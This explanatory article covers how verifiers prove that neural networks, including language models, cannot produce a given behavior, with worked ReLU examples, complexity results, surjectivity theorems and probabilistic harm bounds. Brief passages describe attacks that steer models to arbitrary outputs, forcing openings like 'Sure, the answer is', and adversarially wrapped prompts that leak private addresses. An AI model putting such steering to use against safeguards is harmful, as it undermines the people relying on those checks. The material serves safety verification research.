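# Proofs that a model cannot produce a behavior, and whether they explain it

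## What it means to prove that a model cannot do something

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove what a trained network can and cannot do. Testing a network on a million inputs shows only how it behaves on those inputs, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that neither testing nor deliberate attack can guarantee the absence of errors. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of an unwanted behavior, and tries to prove that no input in the set produces that behavior.

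In a well-known case from aviation, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of its own aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. The paper proved, among other properties, that "clear of conflict" is never issued when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course, which no number of simulated flights could have established.

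The networks in question map numbers to numbers through a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*, lecture notes). Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In most verification research that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Researchers call a unit active when it passes its sum on and inactive when it outputs zero. Verification starts after training, when the weights no longer change.

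### Queries, answers and certificates

A behavior query is the question of whether any input in a given set, called the input region, makes the model's output or internal state meet a specified unwanted condition. The answer is SAT ("satisfiable") if at least one input in the region does so, and UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") if none does.

UNSAT is usually the good result, because the condition being checked usually describes a bad outcome, the negation of a property somebody wants (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*). *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines a network as safe on a region exactly when the query for a counterexample is UNSAT. "Safe" here covers only one condition and one region, so an UNSAT answer about intruders within some distance does not show what happens beyond it.

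A network small enough to work through by hand makes this concrete. It has one input x, which can lie anywhere in [-1, 1], two ReLU units and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(-x)
- y = h1 + h2

For x = 0.4 the first unit gives 0.4, the second gives 0, and y is 0.4. (With a minus sign in the last line it would be the small network that Katz and colleagues use for illustration, whose output always equals its input.) Two behavior queries go with it:

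- **Query A:** is there an x in [-1, 1] for which y reaches 1.5?
- **Query B:** is there an x in [-1, 1] for which h1 and h2 are both at least 0.3?

Query A concerns the output, which any user can see, while Query B concerns the internal state, so someone who watched only y might never notice if its condition held. An engineer who has decided that h1 detects positive inputs and h2 detects negative ones might ask Query B to learn whether both can be strongly active at once. The run at x = 0.4 triggers neither behavior, and a run at x = -0.7 would not either, but testing these two inputs would leave infinitely many others in the interval unchecked.

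A verifier is sound if it never calls a possible behavior impossible, and complete if it can settle every query given enough time, which may be far more time than anybody has. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Developers of practical tools often give up completeness for speed, which is reasonable because an UNSAT from a sound but incomplete verifier still proves that the behavior is impossible. Giving up soundness would defeat the purpose, because users could not tell a mistaken UNSAT from a correct one.

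A verification method that is sound on paper can still be unsound in the running program. Isac and colleagues observe that verification tools contain bugs like any other software, and that rounding errors can build up as a tool manipulates many floating-point equations. These risks are the reason for certificates, which are finite objects that a simple program can use to confirm an UNSAT answer without repeating the search. In practice, a certificate is usually a record of the cases the verifier distinguished, with a little arithmetic attached to each. Gokavarapu argues that every UNSAT verdict in safety-critical work should come with such evidence.

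The reasoning behind an UNSAT answer can be very short. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy network with two inputs, each between 1 and 2, whose output is one ReLU value plus twice another. The output cannot be -1 or lower, because ReLU values are never negative and neither is a sum of them with positive weights. This argument covers infinitely many inputs at once. The paper also notes that a single UNSAT result may have several different proofs, which matters to anyone who wants to call one of them the reason for the result.

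### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

When the answer is SAT, the triggering input is the whole proof. Anyone who has the network can check it by running the network on that input, without trusting the verifier or knowing how it found the input. An UNSAT answer has no such witness, because it is a claim about every input in the region. Soltanalian (2026) writes in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that showing a network is unsafe takes one input that pushes the output over a threshold, while showing it is safe takes an inequality that holds everywhere.

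Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku to explain why finding a solution differs from checking one: solving a puzzle can be painstaking, but checking a completed grid takes seconds. If a misprinted digit leaves the puzzle with no solution, no completed grid can show that. The proof has to be a chain of reasoning that rules out every way of filling in the squares, and nobody can say in advance how long the chain must be. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page on open problems, tells children that the explanation may take a short note or a very long book.

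In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that is short and quick to check. "Short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. The question of whether some input triggers a behavior belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues argued for this by using the triggering input as the proof, which can be checked by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument. Inputs are real numbers, and the argument did not rule out that every triggering input has too many digits for the proof to be short.

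Their repair is to guess instead which ReLU units are active and which are inactive. Once those states are fixed, each unit is a linear function and the query becomes a list of linear inequalities. If the inequalities have a solution, a standard theorem guarantees that they have one that is reasonably short to write down, so every SAT answer has a compact witness.

Proving that a behavior is absent is hard because an UNSAT answer has to hold for every possible pattern of active and inactive units, and a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n patterns. The example network has at most four, which a person can check by hand. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and 2^300 is a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues report that the search can ignore many of the units in practice, which is how they obtained their proofs. In the worst case, this may not be possible. Deciding whether a triggering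 input exists is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Deciding that none exists is therefore coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

It takes very little network to reach that level of difficulty. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved coNP-hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, over any input region that contains even a tiny solid ball. Their hard networks consist of weighted copies of the example network above. Start with a graph, that is, some points with lines between them, and put a positive or negative weight on each line. Give every point i its own input x_i. For every line between points i and j, add this term to the output:

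weight of the line × (ReLU(x_i - x_j) + ReLU(x_j - x_i))

The part in brackets is the example network with x_i - x_j in place of x. If we divide the points into two groups and set the inputs to 0 in one group and 1 in the other, the output is the total weight of the lines that cross between the groups, because lines within a group contribute nothing. Froese and colleagues show that all other inputs are combinations of such settings, and that none of them can give a positive output unless one of these settings does. The output can therefore exceed zero exactly when some division of the points has a positive total, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Proving that this network never outputs a positive number means proving that no division has a positive total, and the number of divisions doubles with each added point.

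Verification can remain hard even when random noise disturbs a network's carefully arranged weights. Soltanalian added noise with a standard deviation of 2^-11, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. In the networks of the proof, the gap between the safe and unsafe cases and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the size of the network, but at this noise level the gap stays larger than the effect of the noise with overwhelming probability. So no sound and complete verifier can have an expected running time that stays polynomial for every network disturbed in this way, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, which few researchers believe. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and a particular one may well be easy.

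A question can be hard to decide even if its answer has a short proof, because that proof may be hard to find. But Isac and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper that a way to produce short proofs for every UNSAT query would prove that NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that the two classes differ, and nobody has publicly settled the question. Go Check Yourself listed the surrounding questions as open on 5 December 2026, and whether P equals NP was also open when Basu and Sabin wrote a week earlier. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain NP problems must take to solve, and published the argument with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains that such a disproof would not establish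 that P equals NP, and the coNP-hardness of verification does not depend on the hypothesis.

If NP and coNP differ, then for any certificate format, some networks that lack a behavior will have no short certificate proving it. Failing to find a proof would then be only weak evidence that the behavior can occur.

### Explaining something that does not happen

A valid certificate establishes that a behavior is absent from the region, but it may not explain why. Most research on explaining neural networks has sought positive explanations, which are accounts of what produced a behavior that occurred. Attributions and circuits both serve this purpose. An attribution scores how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output the model gave. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that researchers hold responsible for a behavior. For the example network at x = 0.4, a positive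 explanation is easy to give: y is 0.4 because the first unit passed the input through while the second stayed at zero.

A negative explanation is an account of why a behavior cannot occur. Since the behavior never occurs, there is no run to trace, so the explanation must rest on a property that holds across the whole input region, such as the fact that ReLU values are never negative.

People often want a negative explanation as part of the answer to an ordinary "why" question. Suppose a collision avoidance system advises a left turn and the operator asks why. An operator who expected a right turn wants to know why the system advised left rather than right, and the answer probably depends on which side the intruder is on. An operator who expected no warning wants to know why the system advised a turn rather than "clear of conflict", and the answer is more likely to be about distance. Philosophers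 call this contrastive explanation. "Why?" often means "why this rather than that?", and a good answer identifies what made the difference, so part of it is about what did not happen.

Still, it is unclear how much of the contrastive idea applies when the claim changes from "did not happen on this input" to "could not happen on any input in the region". The toy network with its sum of ReLU values suggests that a proof can both convince and explain. But a certificate with a hundred thousand cases, each settled by its own arithmetic, may completely convince an engineer without helping them understand the network.

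Impossibility proofs matter in practice because they can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Much of a safety case involves showing that certain things will not happen, and an impossibility proof can be strong evidence for this. But the proof covers only the condition and region specified in advance, while an account of what the model does might reveal a danger that nobody had listed.

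Does a proof that a behavior is impossible explain why the behavior is absent, or only show that it is? Is such a proof better evidence for safety than an account of what the model does?

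## Stating the behavior so that it can be refuted

Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never reveals a customer's email address. A verifier cannot check this claim until someone turns it into a behavior query, which takes three decisions: which inputs the claim covers (the input region), what counts as revealing an address (the unwanted condition), and at which level to state the condition. The level might be an activation inside the network, the next token (the word or word fragment that a language model adds at each step), or the whole response. The certificate will settle only that query, so if the query is badly chosen, the certificate can be worthless even though it is valid.

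### How a valid certificate can be worthless

The region may be too small to matter. If the company certifies its chatbot on a hundred recorded questions and a customer adds a comma to one of them, the proof no longer applies to that question. Small regions are tempting because fewer ReLU units switch between active and inactive inside them, which leaves the verifier fewer cases to rule out.

The condition may miss paraphrases of the harm. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for privacy leaks by checking whether a response contains one of 3,294 addresses from the email archive of the energy company Enron. A response that writes "at" in place of the @ sign would pass. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of three forbidden terms in several of its tests. A response that gives harmful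 instructions without using those terms counts as harmless, while a warning that mentions one of them counts as harmful. Both methods can also use a trained classifier as the judge. A classifier probably catches more paraphrases, but the proof is then about the classifier's verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen test.

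Some queries are UNSAT for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Computer scientists call these answers vacuous. Take the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), and suppose an engineer mistypes the region as "x is at least 0.5 and at most -0.5". No number satisfies both requirements, so every query over this region is UNSAT, even a query about whether y can reach 0.7, which it does at x = 0.7. The certificate would still be valid, since it would need only the fact that 0.5 is greater than -0.5. An impossible condition, such as the model giving a token a probability above 1, causes the same problem.

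One easy safeguard is to delete the condition and run the query again. The answer should now be SAT, and if it is still UNSAT, the region is empty. Another is to run the original query on a network deliberately trained to misbehave. If the answer is also UNSAT, the query does not capture the misbehavior.

A result about a model's internal representations may not carry over to prompts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examines guardrail classifiers, which are models that flag harmful text, over regions of internal representations instead of sets of prompts. The verification found failures without constructing a prompt. There may be no prompt that leads to such a point, in which case the SAT answer is a false alarm for users. An UNSAT answer would cover every prompt whose representation falls inside the region, but somebody would still have to show that harmful prompts land there. The paper also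 fits a statistical model of where harmful inputs lie and certifies how much of that distribution each classifier catches: 90% for the one based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT.

A reasoning model's final answer can similarly differ from what it writes while thinking. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning chains from two such models on coding tasks and selected the chains whose draft code passed a security check. For 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in the other, the final answer still provably had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code. A certificate about the reasoning alone would not have covered these final answers.

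### Why "for any input" is usually too much to claim

The largest possible region is the set of all inputs. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that many impossibility claims about modern networks are false over this region. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. For a surjective network, the query "does some input produce this output?" is therefore SAT for every output, so no certificate can prove that an output is impossible.

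Whether a network is surjective depends on its weights. If they are all zero, for example, every input gives the same output. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call an architecture *almost always surjective* if, for all weight settings except a set of zero volume, the network can produce all outputs except a set of zero volume. Similarly, a line on a dartboard has zero area, and a dart thrown at random will practically never hit it. They argue that training is random enough that it will practically never result in the exceptional weights.

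Their central proof concerns pre-layer normalization, a standard design in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A block of this kind takes a vector x (a list of numbers) and outputs

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here LN (layer normalization) rescales the vector to a standard size, and f is the function the block has learned. The block adds a correction, the output of f, to its input. The length of LN's output is bounded and f is continuous, so the correction has a maximum length, M.

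The rest is easiest to see with single numbers in place of vectors. The correction changes x by at most M. For any target output y, the output is therefore at most y when x = y - M and at least y when x = y + M. The output changes continuously with x, so it equals y somewhere between these two points.

For vectors, the same idea needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point. The values of F(x) = y - f(LN(x)) all lie within M of y, so F maps a large enough ball into itself and has a fixed point x*. Then x* = y - f(LN(x*)), which rearranges to g(x*) = y. The proof uses nothing about f except continuity, so safety training cannot change the result. A chain of surjective blocks is also surjective, so the result extends to whole stacks of GPT-style transformer blocks.

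Without the pass-through and the normalization, surjectivity often fails:

- **Plain ReLU networks** are not almost always surjective. If all the weights leading into one output are positive, that output can never fall below its bias, which is also why y in the small network is never negative. Small changes leave positive weights positive, so networks like this take up real volume among the possible weight settings.
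- **Softmax attention**, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, is not almost always surjective on its own. For many weight settings, making an input vector very long causes the attention on it to vanish, so some large outputs stay out of reach.
- **Retention**, a simplified linear form of attention, is almost always surjective.

Both ReLU networks and softmax attention become surjective inside a pre-normalized block. Jiang and Haghtalab extend the result to image generators that deterministically turn random noise into a picture, so for practically any picture, however harmful, some starting noise produces it. They also prove it for a common robot controller design, where almost any sequence of actions can be triggered by some sequence of observations. That theorem allows arbitrary observation vectors, but a real camera may not be able to produce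 all of them.

An engineer who wants an impossibility proof for such a network has to restrict the input region or change the system. A block never moves a vector by more than M, so no input farther than M from y can produce y. If the region contains only such inputs, the proof takes one line. Changing the system could mean adding a filter on the outputs, since the theorem covers only the unfiltered network. Jiang and Haghtalab regard the theorem as further evidence that safety training is not a sufficient defense by itself.

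### From free vectors to typed prompts

A transformer represents each token by a vector called an embedding. The surjectivity theorem assumes that an attacker can set these vectors freely, but someone typing into a chatbot can only choose tokens from a fixed list. There are finitely many prompts of any given length, so they cannot produce every output vector in a continuum.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the version with free vectors on GPT-2. They took 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. For each position, they used gradient descent to find an input vector that made the final layer decode to the right word. This worked for all 45 texts and took about ten seconds per token. It is very different from a jailbreak, because the attacker supplies a tailored vector at every position and the model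 never continues a text by itself.

When the model continues a text, surjectivity fails. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a simplified generator that feeds its output vector back in as the next input. Each block can move a vector only a limited distance, so consecutive outputs are never farther apart than some constant. This impossibility result holds for every prompt of any length, but it is hard to say which texts, if any, it rules out.

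Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, obtain a related result for whole texts by counting. They assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so each prompt leads to one output. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so vectors that are very close together are stored as the same vector. If the vectors have d entries, stay within a radius r and are stored in steps of size ε, a prompt of m vectors can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length and eventually exceeds this limit. With round figures of 1,000 entries, 2r/ε = 1,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some texts are unreachable once they are more than about 600 times as long as the prompt. Beyond that threshold, the share of texts that are reachable shrinks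 exponentially. Meyer and colleagues also show that almost all sufficiently long texts are unreachable even with prompts of unlimited length.

So most long texts are impossible outputs under greedy decoding, but the counting argument does not identify which ones. A company cannot use it to rule out a particular harmful text, or all the ways of phrasing it. Single tokens, by contrast, are often reachable. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that prompts of at most ten tokens could steer a model to the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time.

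Jiang and Haghtalab stress that their theorem proves only that a triggering input exists, and that finding it may be intractable in the worst case. They do not find this very reassuring, because an attacker needs to succeed only sometimes, and people keep finding jailbreaks in practice. The danger also depends on what the attacker knows. Making a chatbot repeat a dangerous text is of little use to someone who must already have the text, but forcing it to begin with "Sure, the answer is" may be enough to make it supply the rest. With a drone, an attacker may know exactly which trajectory would do damage. Neither the difficulty of the search nor the attacker's knowledge changes the answer to the behavior query, which is SAT even if nobody could ever find the triggering input.

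### A token that can never come first

For some next-token queries, a certificate covering all prompts does exist. The last layer of a language model holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the model's final hidden vector, plus a bias in some models. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call a token unargmaxable if no hidden vector can give it the highest score. Greedy decoding therefore cannot produce an unargmaxable token from any prompt.

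Take a vocabulary of four tokens, no biases, and a hidden vector (a, b):

- token 1 has the vector (1, 0) and scores a
- token 2 has the vector (0, 1) and scores b
- token 3 has the vector (-1, -1) and scores -a - b
- token 4 has the vector (0, 0) and scores 0

Token 4 always scores zero. The scores of tokens 1 to 3 always add up to zero, so the highest of them is at least zero. Token 4 can therefore tie with them when a and b are both zero, but it can never score higher than all three. The certificate is the set of weights 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. A reader can check it by multiplying the vectors of tokens 1 to 3 by these weights and adding the results. The sum is (0, 0), the vector of token 4, so token 4 always scores the average of the other three.

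This certificate both proves and explains the absence. Token 4 lies inside the triangle formed by the other tokens, so whichever way the hidden vector points, one of them lies at least as far in that direction. The argument holds for any prompt and whatever the rest of the network computes, even if the network can reach every hidden vector. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem is consistent with this, since it says an attacker can force a token to the top only if some direction separates its vector from the others.

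Biases can change the answer. If token 4 has a bias of 0.1, it wins at a = b = 0 and in a small triangle around that point. It can then appear only if the network can produce a hidden vector inside the triangle, which we can't determine from the output layer alone.

For a real vocabulary, the query is a list of linear inequalities, one for each rival token, and linear programming can either find a hidden vector that satisfies them all or prove that none exists. This is slow with tens of thousands of tokens, so Grivas and colleagues first ran a quick search for a hidden vector that ranks the token first, and used linear programming only for tokens where the search failed. They assumed that every entry of the hidden vector lies between -100 and 100.

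A check of 150 published models looked for unargmaxable tokens, which can never receive the highest score. None of the 7 language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had any. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all from the same family. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and encoding artifacts. Only two were word stems, one of them from the Russian for "preliminary". The models could still write such words with other tokens, so even a proof that covers all prompts doesn't show that a model can't produce the word.

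Their experiment with random vectors suggests why such tokens are rare. With 10,000 tokens, they expected none once the vectors had more than about 30 entries, and the models they tested had at least 256. Later theory supports this. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the limited size of the hidden vector need not restrict which token comes first, and *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the probabilities of the top few tokens. When unargmaxable tokens do occur, outsiders without the weights may be able to find them using a method from *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which identifies them from the outputs of a commercial interface.

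### From "cannot" to "with probability below p"

Chatbots usually sample, meaning they draw each token at random. The probabilities come from softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Since e to any power is positive, every token has some chance at every step. Token 4 in the example can never have the strictly highest score, but its probability reaches 25% when a and b are both zero. A sampling model can therefore produce any text after any prompt, so the query "can it ever output this?" is always SAT.

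Decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens are an exception. Under top-k sampling, the model draws only from the k most probable tokens, and the rest have no chance of being chosen. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that the model and the decoding rule then jointly determine what can appear. A certificate that relies on such a rule no longer holds when somebody changes the setting.

Nazeri and colleagues show that saying only that a model "can" produce a behavior may tell us little. Their method treats all possible responses to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Once the beginning of a response counts as harmful, every continuation does too, so the method can add the probability of that whole branch to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, however few branches the search has visited. The method chooses which branches to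 search using a direction in the model's activations that separates examples of harmful and harmless responses. If the direction is poor, the search finds fewer harmful branches for the same effort, but the lower bound is still valid.

With about 1,000 generated tokens per test, plain sampling found no harmful responses, while the tree search usually proved that some were possible. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the proven lower bound on the probability of harm ranged from about 10^-34 to 10^-14, depending on how much randomness the sampling settings allowed. For some requests to a small Llama model, it was roughly one in a million. The true probabilities may be much higher. But an event with a probability of 10^-34 is no reason to reject a model, so the useful claim is that the probability of harm stays below some threshold p.

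The right p depends on how much people use the model. At one in a million per response, a billion responses would contain about a thousand violations on average. Sampling can support a threshold like this, but only with a stated level of confidence. After 1,000 harmless responses, the standard Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper limit of about 0.37% at 95% confidence, and a limit of one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless responses. *C-SafeGen* (2026) provides a bound of this statistical type for generation under safety guardrails: the true risk stays below the limit with a probability chosen in advance. (Researchers can also estimate much rarer events if they give up the guarantee.)

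Deterministic bounds have no such chance of error. BEAVER, a tool by Wadhwa and colleagues, also explores the tree of responses, but it tracks three quantities: the total probability of finished responses that pass the test, of those that fail it, and of everything still unresolved. Suppose that after a few runs of the model these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The probability of a violation is then between 0.2 and 0.5. If a further run shows that 0.25 of the unresolved 0.3 passes the test, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25. The range is correct at every step, so the user can stop at any time.

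BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every response above a given probability in fewer runs of the model. A response can only become less probable as it grows, so any method must extend every unfinished response above that probability, and BEAVER extends no others.

They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, many wrapped in adversarial instructions. A prompt counted as risky if the violation probability was provably above 10%, as safe if it was provably at most 10%, and as open otherwise. The table gives the number of each for two of the tasks.

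| Model | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxic text (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that samples responses, with less than a quarter of the computation. Each prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues also implemented the method of Nazeri and colleagues, which certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did on the same budget. That method cannot certify any prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on the probability of harm.

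BEAVER is much better at proving danger than at proving safety. To show that a violation has a probability below p, it must bring the unresolved probability below p. In the toxicity test, the search left between a fifth and two fifths of the probability unresolved on average, but a threshold of one in a million would require resolving 99.9999% of it. The responses in these two tasks were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation required grows quickly with length. The bounds hold for one prompt at a time and for sampling at the standard temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

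To generalize beyond individual prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a large set of requests combined with adversarial instructions. They then applied the Clopper-Pearson formula to the share that BEAVER had proved risky. For each of the five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy set have a more than 10% chance of leaking an Enron address. The bound for each prompt is exact, but the conclusion about the whole set is a statistical inference from 300 prompts and does not apply to prompts outside that set.

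## Proving that no input triggers the behavior

Verifiers generally start with an argument that takes little computation and move to one that takes more if the first fails. The small network from the first section shows why they need more than one kind of argument. It has an input x between -1 and 1, two units h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(-x), and the output y = h1 + h2. Query A is whether y can reach 1.5, and Query B is whether h1 and h2 can both be at least 0.3. Both queries are UNSAT, but proving A requires careful bounds, while proving B requires an argument by cases.

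### Interval bounds

Bound propagation with intervals is the method that requires the least computation. The verifier works through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. Since x lies between -1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these bounds puts y between 0 and 2. That range includes 1.5, so the verifier cannot answer Query A yet.

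No input gives y = 2, because that would require h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, and so x = 1 and x = -1 at the same time. The intervals give the range of each unit but leave out that both units depend on the same x. The result is still sound, because the true range of y (0 to 1) lies inside the computed one, but it is too loose to be useful here.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a and b lie between -1 and 1, one layer turns them into a + b and a - b, and the next layer takes the sum and difference of those. The results are 2a and 2b, which lie between -2 and 2. Interval bounds give -2 to 2 after the first layer and -4 to 4 after the second, which is twice as wide as the true range. Every further pair of such layers doubles that factor, so after ten pairs the bounds are about a thousand times too wide.

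### Linear relaxations

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two closely related methods, keep track of the shared input by bounding each unit with linear functions of the previous layer instead of two fixed numbers. A ReLU is not linear, so the verifier needs straight lines that stay above and below it.

Call the sum that enters a unit s and its output z, and suppose that earlier bounds put s between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always active and z = s. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and z = 0. Researchers call such units stable, and they need no approximation. The remaining units, with l below 0 and u above 0, are unstable. The graph of an unstable ReLU has a flat piece from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising piece from (0, 0) to (u, u). Joining the two ends gives a triangle with three sides:

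- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u(s - l)/(u - l)

The last side is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is a relaxation: it contains every input-output pair the unit can produce and some it cannot. Gokavarapu proves that it is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU when only l and u are known. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The triangle's area is u|l|/2, so halving both bounds shrinks it to a quarter of that. Verifiers therefore spend a lot of effort tightening the bounds on intermediate layers.

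In the small network, l = -1 and u = 1 for both units. The sum entering the first unit is x and the sum entering the second is -x, so the upper sides of the triangles are:

- h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2
- h2 ≤ (1 - x)/2

When we add them, x cancels and y is at most 1, so Query A is UNSAT. The bound is exact, since y = 1 when x = 1.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the unit raises the output, or with a lower line if the unit reduces the output. This expresses the bound in terms of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs are left. It then evaluates the expression at the inputs in the region that make it largest.

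The verifier can use any lower bound z ≥ a·s with a between 0 and 1, because the line a·s never rises above the ReLU. A bad choice of a can make the bound on the output much looser. For example, adding h1 ≥ a·x and h2 ≥ -b·x gives y ≥ (a - b)x. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 guarantees only that y is at least -1, while setting a = b guarantees that y is at least 0, which is the true minimum.

### The certificate inside the bound

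The argument for Query A is already a certificate. Move all variables to the left, write y as h1 + h2, and list the two upper bounds with the unwanted condition:

- h1 - x/2 ≤ 0.5
- h2 + x/2 ≤ 0.5
- -h1 - h2 ≤ -1.5

If we multiply each line by 1 and add them up, all the variables cancel, leaving 0 ≤ -0.5. This is false, so the three lines cannot all hold. The multipliers (1, 1, 1) form a Farkas vector, named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas. To check the answer, someone needs to do this addition and confirm that the first two lines lie above the ReLUs for every x in the region.

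Farkas' lemma covers the general case. Write a list of linear constraints as Av ≤ b, where v contains the variables, A their coefficients and b the right-hand sides. The constraints contradict each other exactly when there is a vector w of multipliers such that

- no entry of w is negative,
- wA = 0, so that all variables cancel, and
- w·b < 0.

Gokavarapu turns these conditions into a short checking procedure that accepts the certificate exactly when they all hold. Showing that such a vector proves a contradiction is easy. The lemma also says that every contradictory list of linear constraints has such a vector, which is harder to show.

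Linear constraints are an exception to the rule that absence is harder to certify than presence. Any solution proves that the constraints can be satisfied, and when there is no solution, one number per constraint is enough to prove it. The coNP-hardness described in the first section comes entirely from the fact that each ReLU can be in either of two states.

The backward pass of a method like CROWN produces these multipliers as it runs. If the output had been 3·h1 + h2, the verifier would have used the first upper bound three times and the second once to get y ≤ x + 2, then used x ≤ 1 to get y ≤ 3. The multipliers for these three constraints would be 3, 1 and 1. The verifier only has to save the multipliers to produce a certificate.

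### Splitting into cases

Linear relaxation fails on Query B. At x = 0, the triangles allow h1 and h2 to be as high as 0.5, so they allow h1 = h2 = 0.3, and both values meet the unwanted condition. The real network gives h1 = h2 = 0 at that input, so the point is spurious, but the verifier can't rule it out with the triangles alone.

A tighter relaxation would not help either. The network gives (h1, h2) = (0, 0) at x = 0, (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = -1. An average of these runs with weights of 40%, 30% and 30% is exactly the spurious point. Any convex set that contains the three real runs also contains their averages. So every convex relaxation of the whole region must admit this point, however cleverly somebody designs it. (The threshold matters: if Query B had required 0.6 from each unit, the bound h1 + h2 ≤ 1 would have settled it at once.)

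It can help to imagine that each unit has a switch, set to 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. Gokavarapu shows that the triangle is what we get by allowing the switch to take any value in between. At the spurious point, the switch of each unit sits somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, which is impossible in the real network. The remedy is to force the switch to one side and treat the two possibilities separately. For Query B, one split on the sign of x does this for both units:

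- **If x ≤ 0,** the first unit is inactive and h1 = 0. But the query requires h1 ≥ 0.3.
- **If x ≥ 0,** then -x ≤ 0, so the second unit is inactive and h2 = 0. But the query requires h2 ≥ 0.3.

In the first case, adding h1 ≤ 0 and -h1 ≤ -0.3 gives 0 ≤ -0.3, so the Farkas vector is (1, 1). The second case works the same way with h2. Every x belongs to at least one case, so Query B is UNSAT.

The certificate for such an argument is a proof tree. Its root is the original query, every branching point is a case split, and every leaf holds a Farkas vector. The tree is a valid proof if the branches at each split cover all possibilities and the constraints at each leaf are contradictory. The tree for Query B has one split and two leaves.

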